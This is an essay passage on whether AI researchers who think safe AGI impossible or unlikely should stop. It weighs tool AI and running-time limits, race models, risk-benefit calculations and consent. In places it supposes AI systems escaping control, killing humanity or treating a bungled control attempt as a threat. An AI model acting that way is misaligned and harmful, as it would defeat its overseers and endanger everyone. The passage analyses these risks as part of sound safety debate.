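A researcher who accepts the argument still has to decide what to stop doing. The simplest choice is to leave the field. Yudkowsky did something similar when he gave up his early plan to build an AGI. Leaving makes sense under any of the four claims about impossibility, if the researcher thinks that the risk is high and that their work adds to it. Strict impossibility would also give safety researchers a reason to change jobs, or at least to admit that they could only delay the disaster.

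Researchers could also keep working on AI but build only systems that are limited in some way. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a version of this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and Karnofsky explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it.

Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built an AGI far more intelligent than people, along with a formal argument that its goals were friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the institute switched the AGI on and let it reshape the world. The argument might contain a mistake, or its definition of safety might be wrong, as often happens in cryptography even after decades of practice.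 The AGI might also have the right goals but a mistaken picture of the world. His underlying worry was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

This sounds like a case for giving up on AGI, but Karnofsky was objecting to one way of building it. He thought that developers should build tools and not agents. Google Maps, his example of a tool, compares possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He described the difference as a matter of two instructions:

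| | First instruction | Second instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Work out which action would best achieve the aim | Carry out the action |
| Tool | Work out which action would best achieve the aim | Show people the action and its likely effects |

Karnofsky thought an AGI could work like this too. If it needed more data, it could explain why and leave people to decide whether to collect it. Since it would have no aims of its own, it would have no reason to trick anyone. People could use it to study the safety of agents, and could test their ideas before relying on them. He considered tools dangerous, but much less so than agents.

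An obvious weakness of the proposal is that tools and agents share the first instruction, so somebody with a powerful tool could turn it into an agent by changing the second. AI companies now sell agents that run programs and use websites for their customers. Karnofsky had heard the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that a programmer that reckless wouldn't use a theory of friendliness either, so the remedy was security to prevent people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair point against the Singularity Institute, but the tool proposal then depends on somebody keeping the tools secure.

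The proposal also assumes that programmers write the two instructions separately. Developers who train a system on examples and rewards can't separate them so cleanly. If people can't understand a tool's plans well enough to check them, it matters less that a person carries them out.

A commenter on the 2012 dialogue suggested limiting an AI's running time instead. If analysis showed that a program would need at least 35 minutes to become more capable than a person, the commenter argued, researchers could safely run it for half an hour. Somebody objected that learning comes in jumps, and that an exceptional program might surpass a person far sooner than an average one would. He would have stopped it after a minute or less. The first commenter agreed that no running time would be safe without a reliable way to calculate the limit, but thought that finding such a method was an engineering problem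 worth studying.

The limits that make sense depend on what a person thinks is impossible. Someone who thinks nobody can guarantee that an agent is safe could still build a tool. Someone who believes in strict impossibility would have to stay with narrow systems built for particular problems, as Yampolskiy recommends, because Karnofsky's tool would still be an AGI.

Stopping could also mean holding back capabilities research until safety research has caught up, which is what Muehlhauser wanted. This fits the not-in-time claim best, because it would give safety researchers the time they lack. It is also reasonable for someone who thinks the risk is substantial and research could reduce it. If safe AGI is strictly impossible, safety research would never catch up, so there would be nothing to wait for.

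Karnofsky's 90% seems to count against this option, and readers discussed it in a separate thread, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*. One replied that even the most dedicated team might fail, but that not trying was worse, because an AGI built without such an effort would almost certainly be unfriendly. If building an AGI without trying to make it friendly carried a 99% chance of disaster, and trying lowered that to 90%, then trying would make a good outcome ten times as likely. But this compares two ways of building an AGI, and a 90% chance of disaster is still an excellent reason not to build one.

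Some people in that thread speculated that a failed attempt at friendliness could be worse than no attempt, which would mean that safety research can do harm. An AI that cared nothing about people might kill them all, but one that was almost friendly might keep them alive in a terrible world. One commenter thought that the easiest way to build an evil AI would be to try to build a friendly one and "get the sign of something wrong", so that it tried to increase suffering instead of reducing it. Another suggested that an AI might see a bungled attempt to control it as a threat, though he thought this fairly unlikely.

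The last option is to campaign for a ban. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Nate Soares argued that increasingly powerful AI puts humanity on a path to extinction unless countries act together. The host, Jon Bateman, asked whether the United States, China and other major powers could agree to freeze the technology worldwide.

People can want a ban without thinking that safe AGI is impossible. *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, reports that AI researchers on average see a 14% chance of very bad outcomes, such as human extinction, once people build a superintelligent AI. It compares this risk to boarding a test flight when aircraft engineers think the plane has a 14% chance of crashing.

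Few people would, but the engineers could improve the plane and try again later. A pause makes sense if people can use it to lower the risk, so it fits the not-in-time and substantial-risk claims. If strict impossibility were true, a pause would only postpone the disaster, so a ban would have to be permanent. The no-guarantee claim doesn't support a pause or a permanent ban unless the remaining risk is also high.

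A researcher may reject the fourth premise because she thinks her resignation would change nothing, since somebody else would take her job. She could still support a ban, which, unlike the other options, would also apply to her replacement.

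## Does it matter if others will build AGI anyway?

The excuse that somebody else will do it anyway is much older than AI research. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish version of a paper he first published in 1975, begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't.

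Some AGI researchers defend their work by saying that it makes no difference, because AGI would arrive at the same time and in the same state without them. If true, this would excuse almost anyone in a crowded field. Others say that their work makes things better, because their rivals would take less care. This would excuse only researchers who are more careful than their rivals and have a real chance of building AGI first.

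### "It makes no difference"

According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's notes for an ethics course, Glover judged such cases by their consequences alone. He thought an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference, which would clear the weapons scientist if he described the facts accurately. But Glover also thought that people claim to make no difference far too readily.

One mistake is what he called a size illusion. Someone may think that their gift to famine relief won't matter to anyone because it won't end the famine. But if it saves one person, it matters a great deal to that person.

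Another mistake is to ignore harms that are too small to notice. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells an example in which 100 bandits raid a village of 100 tribesmen, and each bandit eats one tribesman's lunch of 100 beans. The next week the bandits have moral qualms, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Nobody can tell 99 beans from 100, so each bandit believes he has hurt no one, but the tribesmen are as hungry as they were the week before. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for his share of the total, which is 100 beans, or one whole lunch.

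The same reasoning applies to a large research field. If 1,000 people together bring AGI forward by a year, each person's share is nearly nine hours, even if nobody could detect any one person's effect.

But the weapons scientist has a better excuse than the bandits. His contribution may be large, but somebody else would make it if he didn't. If another hungry man were waiting to replace any bandit who stayed at home, the village would lose all its beans either way. Shelly Kagan (2011) describes the general problem for people who judge acts by their results. The outcome is bad if enough people act, yet no single person's act seems to make a difference. One common answer is that people rarely know they make no difference. For example, a resignation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of delaying AGI by a year delays it by nearly nine hours on average.

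AGI researchers aren't perfectly replaceable. A company usually hires the best candidate it can get, so the next one is probably a little worse or would leave a gap in another project. The better a researcher is, the less she can excuse her work by saying that someone else would do it. Her departure may also influence other people. Glover pointed out that some effects spiral. For example, a political party that loses votes looks like a lost cause, so it loses more. A few well-known resignations could hurt a company's recruiting in a similar way.

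Some philosophers would reject the excuse even for a perfectly replaceable person. Bernard Williams imagined a traveller, Jim, who can shoot one villager or watch a captain shoot that villager and nineteen others. Williams thought it mattered that Jim himself would be killing someone, and not only how many people died. Glover discussed this idea as the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the novelist who said that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Even if the principle is wrong, the weapons scientist has less justification than Jim. Jim would save nineteen people by shooting, whereas a scientist who really is replaceable saves nobody by taking the job and changes only who gets the salary.

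Glover also worried that if people came to believe that harmless-seeming contributions to a terrible outcome were acceptable, they would probably excuse all sorts of bad behaviour with poor arguments that it changed nothing. He discussed keeping the principle secret for that reason, but it is too late to keep it from AI developers.

### Legg's argument for getting there first

In September 2008, Shane Legg commented on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a post about giving up an early plan to build an AGI. Legg understood the new plan to be to solve Friendly AI first and build a powerful AGI only afterwards. He thought this was risky because anyone who worked on friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and because solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He concluded that a group that insisted on this order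 would probably lose the race, and its work would be unlikely to affect the future.

Most AI researchers Legg talked to, including some who expected superintelligent machines within decades, thought AGI safety was a crazy idea. If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one "that will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because nobody had considered safety.

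Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know that your plan leads somewhere good. He said that a project that leaves out friendliness is "just working for destruction". Yudkowsky agreed, and argued that developers can't add friendliness to a finished AGI. He thought that requiring friendliness ruled out most designs from the start. He also said that researchers had to stop thinking about their rivals before they could see how hard the problem was, because its difficulty doesn't depend on how much time anyone has.

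Nesov did take the race into account. He conceded that if you know a plan has some chance of success, say 1%, you should use it when the alternative is a 99.9% chance of doom. He objected to plans that people merely hoped had a 1% chance. He thought an AGI would be safe only if its goals matched human values in great detail, and that slightly wrong goals would be as deadly as very wrong ones.

He compared it to guessing a secret key of 150 bits when you know the first 100. Finding ten more at the last minute is a lot of progress, but it still leaves about a trillion possibilities, so if you get only one guess, you will almost certainly fail.

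Legg complained that Nesov was repeating slogans about nature not caring how hard people try. He replied in kind that nature doesn't care how committed you are to Friendly AI theory if somebody else launches the first AGI. He then asked for a concrete case where Nesov would not want to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible. Nesov didn't give one. He said he didn't object to safety work on an existing AGI design if its developers waited to launch it until they had solved the whole problem. He thought anything less wouldn't improve the odds.

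The two disagreed mainly about how much safety you get from unfinished safety work. Legg's preference makes sense if half the work gives you a substantial part of the safety. If it gives you almost none, a careful project that launches with half the work done is hardly better than a careless one. Neither had evidence that could settle this. Tim Tyler, a commenter, thought it was common sense to expect a range of better and worse outcomes rather than a simple pass or fail.

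Another commenter, Yvain, accepted that the race mattered but drew a more cautious conclusion than Legg. Yvain argued that a project whose unfinished AGI would already be safer than a rival's should keep working on safety until the last moment at which it could still win. This gives the project a reason to delay, but it has to know how close its rivals are. Yudkowsky replied that careless researchers would waste a lot of time, and that people could only be so intelligent and still make such a basic mistake. A later commenter, William Quixote, pointed out that intelligent people may care less about risks to others, or may work for institutions that push them to take those risks. His objection looks stronger today, because frontier developers employ many people who understand the danger well, such as Hubinger at Anthropic.

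### When joining the race would help

Suppose someone will build AGI, and a careful project is deciding whether to compete. Let *a* be the chance that the project builds it first, *s* the chance that humanity survives if it does, and *r* the chance that humanity survives if a rival does. Let *d* be how much the chance of survival falls because the project's entry makes everyone hurry.

If the project stays out, the chance of survival is *r*. If it joins, the chance is *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *r* − *d*. Joining therefore helps only if:

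*a*(*s* − *r*) > *d*

For example, suppose the project has a 20% chance of being first, and humanity would have a 60% chance of surviving its AGI and a 40% chance of surviving a rival's. Then *a*(*s* − *r*) is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Joining raises the chance of survival from 40% to 44% if it doesn't speed up the race. If it does, and the faster race lowers the chance of survival by more than four percentage points, joining does more harm than good.

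| Case | *a* | *s* | *r* | Largest acceptable *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much safer than its rivals | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Slightly safer than its rivals | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Nesov's known 1% plan, with doom otherwise 99.9% likely | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0018 |
| Strict impossibility | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nesov and Legg could both accept this inequality. Legg thought even imperfect safety work would make *s* noticeably larger than *r*, while Nesov thought both would be almost zero unless someone had a plan they knew could work.

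If safe AGI is strictly impossible, *s* and *r* are both zero. It then makes no difference who wins the race, so nobody can justify joining it by being more careful than the others. The only thing left to gain is time. For eight billion people, one extra day of life adds up to about 22 million person-years, and one extra hour to about 900,000. A researcher who brings everyone's death forward by an hour may feel that she has hardly changed anything, but this is Glover's size illusion. Her remaining defence would be that somebody else would bring it forward just as much.

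The race defence can still work under the other claims about impossibility. Someone who thinks only that nobody can guarantee safety may believe that *s* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.5. Someone who thinks safe AGI won't come in time probably thinks both are tiny, so the defence could justify speeding up the race only very slightly.

However, the builder has to estimate *s* for his own project, and he is unlikely to be neutral about it. Suppose five companies are equally likely to win, and each believes that its own AGI would give humanity a 60% chance while any other would give 40%. Each then expects a four-point gain from entering, since it has a 20% chance of winning and a 20-point advantage if it wins. If each also thinks that its entry lowers humanity's chance by only three points, all five will decide to compete. Together they may reduce that chance by up to fifteen points, and at most one of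 them brings the four-point gain, because at most one can be right about its advantage.

The estimates also depend on one another. A project good enough to have a large chance of winning is also good enough to frighten its rivals, so a large *a* usually comes with a large *d*. A project too weak to affect its rivals' plans has a small *d*, but it probably won't win either.

The inequality also assumes that somebody will build AGI whatever the project does. Suppose instead that staying out would give a one-in-fifteen chance that nobody ever builds it. With *r* at 40%, this would raise the chance of survival by another four percentage points, which is the most the careful project could gain in the example. So even if joining the race doesn't make anyone hurry, the defence works with these numbers only if others are very nearly certain to build AGI anyway.

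A careful researcher could also use safety expertise to improve *r* without trying to win. One commenter in the 2008 thread noted that if Yudkowsky finished a theory of friendliness just as someone else finished an AGI, they might be able to combine the two. Raising *r* from 40% to 45% would add five points, more than the careful project could gain in the example. This works only if the research applies to other people's designs and they are willing to use it. Legg might have objected that only those who build an AGI can learn enough to make it safe.

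### What a race does to careful people

Carl Shulman, who also commented in 2008, thought it wasn't necessarily wrong to cut back on precautions because a rival was more reckless, but that people could easily apply this argument in a biased way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explored what happens when everyone reasons this way, by modelling a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety.

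In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds; if it fails, the result is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

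Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all the teams choose the same safety level, *S*. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *S* × *e* to the team. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and now its AI would be slightly more dangerous if it won, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting corners until the gain and the cost are equal:

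*S* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise they settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own behaviour, even though everyone might be better off if they all took more care. Armstrong and colleagues worked out similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

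| What teams know about capability | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do. The risk falls as capability (μ) rises, because skill then matters more and skimping on safety gains a team less. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when no team knows how any team is doing, including itself. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry.

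More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. In this version only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

All the teams in the model have the same motives, but one can add a careful newcomer. With two rivals, an enmity of 1, μ at 1 and nobody knowing anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 50%. If a third team joins and behaves like the others, the teams' safety level falls from 0.50 to about 0.33 and the risk rises to 67%. If the third team instead takes every precaution, whatever its rivals do, it wins fewer than 4 races in 100 because it gives them such a large head start. The rivals respond to the extra competition by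 cutting their safety level from 0.50 to about 0.48. This almost exactly cancels the benefit of the newcomer's occasional safe wins, so the risk stays at about 50%.

This result depends on the numbers, and a newcomer with unusual talent would do better. But it illustrates why good intentions aren't enough. The careful team could win more often by taking fewer precautions, but that would reduce the advantage that was its reason for joining. And if a team comes to believe that only it can handle AGI responsibly, it will see a rival's success as close to a disaster. That increases its enmity, which in the model gives it a reason to take less care.

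The model leaves out a lot, including the possibility of more than one winner, negotiation between teams, and learning about safety during the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes learning. In his model, companies divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower race gives people more time to learn before AI becomes very dangerous.

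Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three had to follow a single rule, chosen to serve their joint interests, on how much computing power to put into capabilities research, the same progress would take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

Gan attributes the difference to each company wanting the prize for finishing first and counting only its own share of the losses from a catastrophe that would hurt them all. Adding companies strengthens the incentive to race. If one company slows down to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so slowing down alone achieves much less than the rule would.

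Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model until racing companies chose that speed, so these figures don't measure how fast real companies race. The benefit of slowing down also depends on his assumptions about danger and learning. If the danger came only from having AI systems in use, and were the same at every level of capability, going slower would increase the risk by exposing people to it for longer.

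Gan's model also shows that different kinds of openness can have opposite effects. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams took more risks when they knew how capable their rivals were. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish everything they learn about building more capable AI slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead by racing. He acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some of their work private.

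### Have careful entrants slowed the race?

People concerned about safety started several of today's frontier developers. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and the founders of OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021 also gave safety as a reason for starting a new company. Each company became a strong competitor. The companies may also have trained safety researchers, developed methods that others copied, and won arguments about precautions that would never have come up at a careless company. We don't know what would have happened without them, so it is hard to tell which effect was larger.

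*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists several ways the harm could outweigh the good. It argues that a race would leave less time for alignment research, take money and attention away from it, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. It also warns that people willing to abandon safety may get to superintelligence first. These harms are plausible, and all of them belong in *d*, but the paper doesn't measure how much any particular company has added to them.

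In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the most recent agreement between competitors. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In his model, audits can reduce the risk if they lead companies to put more effort into safety, but each company still gains as much as before from going faster. A careful entrant that helped to bring about such an agreement could claim to have raised its rivals' *r*, but not to have slowed them down.

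Better evidence would have to come from the companies' decisions. If rivals brought forward their releases whenever a careful company launched a new model, that company's *d* would be large. If rivals adopted its safety methods even when these were expensive, the company would be raising *r*. And if it repeatedly held back a system that would have put it in the lead, outsiders would have some reason to believe its estimate of *s*. A company that relies on the race defence should be willing to publish its estimates of all four numbers and the results that would change them.

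## Could the benefits justify building AGI in spite of the risk?

A person can believe that AGI may well kill everyone, hope that it won't, and still have a consistent reason to build it. They may expect to gain more from it than they lose, or expect that people in general will. Both beliefs are open to dispute, and the first isn't very noble, but neither requires self-deception. So continuing to work on AGI doesn't by itself show that researchers are biased.

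### Private gains and shared losses

Katja Grace set out the selfish case for building AGI despite the risk in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022). She argued that people would probably keep deploying dangerous AI systems even if they knew the danger, because most of the harm would fall on others.

One of her examples is a person who can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. This person believes that such AI systems are gradually taking power away from humanity, and cares about this. But hiring one AI lawyer adds very little to the problem and saves $9,900.

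In another of Grace's examples, a developer has to decide whether to deploy the largest model so far, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the one that threatens humanity. If calling off the project would end the developer's career, stopping makes sense only for someone who values humanity's future at least 100 times as much as that career. This developer values it less than ten times as much.

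People who expect others to build AGI anyway see even less harm in building it themselves, which is the excuse Glover examined. People who reason this way might all hire AI lawyers, even if they would all vote to ban them.

Grace expected such situations to be common, partly because the harm might take decades to arrive and people today care much less about future strangers than about themselves. Her argument explains why well-informed people might build AGI, but it doesn't justify building it, since a factory owner who dumps waste into a river to save money may also understand the harm he is causing.

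### Trading a short life for a chance of a long one

Even someone with no interest in money might want AGI built for the chance of a much longer life. Suppose a person expects to live 40 more years without AGI and 400 if AGI goes well. If AGI has a probability *p* of killing everyone immediately, building it gives this person 400 × (1 − *p*) expected years. That is more than 40 whenever *p* is below 1 − 40/400, or 90%.

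In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the same kind of calculation for everyone now alive. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old. The average person would then live another 1,400 years, and the threshold would rise to 97%. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

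The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If AGI added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 33%. If people valued each future year 3% less than the one before, a common assumption in economics, Bostrom's formulas would give a threshold of about 44% instead of 97%. The threshold would also fall, from 90% to 50%, if ordinary medical research would give the person in the first example 200 years anyway. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom hadn't estimated the chance of such a breakthrough. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer for AGI.

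Caring about one's children lowers the threshold only a little, because they also stand to gain from AGI. A parent with 40 years left and a child with 70 would together risk 110 years for a chance of 800, which puts the threshold at 86%. This assumes that the parent cares only about how long the child lives.

People who don't exist yet make a much bigger difference, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, and they could live without AGI. Let *F* be the value of all future people's lives, measured in life-years for each person now alive, and suppose that AGI would make their lives neither longer nor better. Building AGI is then worth the risk only if (1 − *p*)(400 + *F*) is more than 40 + *F*, so *p* must be below 360/(400 + *F*).

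| Value of future people, in life-years per living person (*F*) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 400 | 45% |
| 3,600 | 9% |
| 36,000 | 1% |

Bostrom conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, which is over a million for each person alive today. Anyone who gave all those lives full weight would accept a risk of only about four in a million.

Bostrom left future people out on purpose. He told critics in the LessWrong discussion that he wouldn't endorse this viewpoint all things considered, but thought it worth finding out what it implied. He also argued that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but spending little on distant generations doesn't imply indifference to whether they exist. One critic pointed out that many living people want humanity to continue, so even an analysis limited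 to existing people should count that wish.

If AGI were certain to cause immediate catastrophe, no benefit could justify building it, because nobody would live to enjoy it. Someone who thinks friendly AI is strictly impossible could still argue for building AGI if the catastrophe would come later. If AGI gave everyone 60 good years and then killed them all, a person with 40 years left would gain 20 years, but a newborn who would otherwise have lived past 60 would lose years.

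### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for becoming richer. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. The answer depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists express as a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, but if γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit no matter how much income grows.

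Americans today value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. Jones showed that they should use the AI until this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is ten. If γ is 1, the ratio rises so slowly that they should continue for 40 years. They would then be 55 times as rich, but would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at all, for either value of γ. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is.

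In his second model, people face the whole risk once, at the start. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because extra consumption adds less and less to well-being as people get richer. The value of a longer life doesn't shrink in this way, and halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) wondered whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". If so, an AI founder could accept a one-in-three risk without any mistake in his reasoning, but he would be choosing for billions of people who are more risk averse than he is.

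If AI brings no gain in life expectancy, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as people give future generations more weight. But if AI halves the death rate, Jones found that giving those generations more weight can push the acceptable risk above 90%, because they would all live longer too. This result assumes that a larger total of life-years is better however it comes about. Jones also treated a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, because humanity would survive the second disaster.

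Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious. They find that a benevolent planner who acts for all of humanity and has a realistic dislike of risk would pay a great deal to reduce the danger, and might give up the technology altogether if the danger could not be eliminated. The result reverses only if extra consumption can increase well-being without limit.

People who favour building AGI should also want to spend heavily on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on this would be justified in most of his scenarios, even with no weight given to future generations.

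### When to launch

Launching now and never launching aren't the only choices. In another of Bostrom's models, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at their present rate. The best time to launch is when another year of research would save no more life than another year of waiting would cost. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, that point comes when the risk is down to about 19%. One more year would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but around 2.5% of people would die before they could benefit. Without discounting, his formula gives these waiting times:

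| Risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of it a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

In Bostrom's model, someone who thinks safety work is hopeless and the risk will never fall should launch AGI immediately at any risk below 97% (the first column of waiting times), since waiting only lets more people die. Wang's critics drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if nobody can make AGI safer, people have all the more reason not to build it. They differ because Bostrom counts only people alive today, nearly all of whom will be dead within a century if nobody builds AGI.

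Bostrom then considered a more realistic case, in which researchers learn fastest once they have an AGI to study but haven't yet released it. Under many assumptions, the best plan was to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan works only if the developers do pause, and he admitted that competition makes this harder, since the leading company is only a few months ahead. He thought pausing early was also risky, because people might lose patience before the dangerous stage or the work might move to less scrupulous developers.

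Bostrom wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but readers may not remember that. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so they would launch sooner than humanity should. He concluded that spreading safety techniques may sometimes increase the danger. For example, a builder who would launch at any risk below 50% holds off while the risk is 60%, but launches once a new technique lowers it to 40%.

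### Other dangers, and AI successors

AGI might also protect humanity from other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. Suppose these carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or about 9.5% over a century. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival could then accept almost that much risk from an AGI that removed them. But if the choice is between AGI now and AGI in ten years, launching now avoids only ten years of these dangers, or about a 1% chance of extinction. Waiting would be safer if the extra decade of safety research lowered the risk from AGI by even slightly more than that.

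The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has used this argument to set his own limit at a 2% risk of extinction, which he calls his Faust parameter. Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, because humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases if each carried a 2% risk. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a LessWrong essay, therefore opposes taking such a risk even once, but makes an exception for AI that lowers the total risk. A commenter replied that a successful AGI could end the repeated risks by making humanity safe for good. He also thought that extinction from anything other than AGI was very unlikely for many decades, which leaves little risk for an AGI to remove.

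A few people, sometimes called AI successionists, would be content for AI to replace humanity. For them, human extinction needn't be a catastrophe, so even the strict impossibility of friendly AI gives them no reason to stop. But their view depends on the successors having lives worth living, or at least doing something worthwhile. Anyone who thinks that developers can't control what an AGI will want has little reason to be confident that the successors would do either. Even a wonderful successor wouldn't compensate the people it killed.

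### Who agreed to the risk?

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, begins his paper by imagining you and your family in a taxi. A drawbridge starts to rise, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. It would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, but the driver did at least ask, while AI companies haven't asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

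AGI offers far more than the five minutes at stake in the bridge analogy, and Bostrom would add that not building AGI is also fatal, only more slowly. But his own comparison with surgery makes the problem worse, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation is clearly a good bet. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all.

It is hard to say what consent would require. If everyone had a veto, the acceptable risk would be whatever the most cautious person on Earth would accept, which is probably none. Häggström concedes that a universal veto would have stopped most of the technological progress that made people rich. He asks instead that a solid majority of the world's population agree, which would bring the limit closer to what an ordinary person would accept. He doubts that such a person would take even a 1% risk of dying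 in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000, and he cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow down AI development.

Defenders of AGI can reply that a delay also harms people who never agreed to it. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. Their interests should count, but failing to rescue someone is usually less serious than exposing them to a new danger, and a vote would at least include the dying along with the healthy. A researcher who would accept a 20% risk for herself has a good reason to argue for AGI in public and try to win that vote. If she builds it before winning, she imposes the risk on others without their consent, like the taxi driver who jumps the bridge without asking his passengers.

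## What is motivated reasoning, and how can it be told from honest disagreement?

A researcher can have a good argument for building AGI and still be building it for some other reason. Yudkowsky came to believe this about himself. In his 2008 essay, he says he looked back in late 2002 at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realised it would have killed him if anyone had managed to build it. He had carefully argued that the wisest choice was to go ahead at full speed, which he had already planned to do. He had even claimed to allow for the risk of a fundamental mistake. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI, but he still hadn't stopped.

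Yudkowsky gives two explanations, one of which is status. AGI researchers respected people who had code, or who at least said they were ready to write some as soon as they got funding. Anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost their respect. He had absorbed the same attitude, so admitting he wasn't ready would have hurt even if nobody else had heard.

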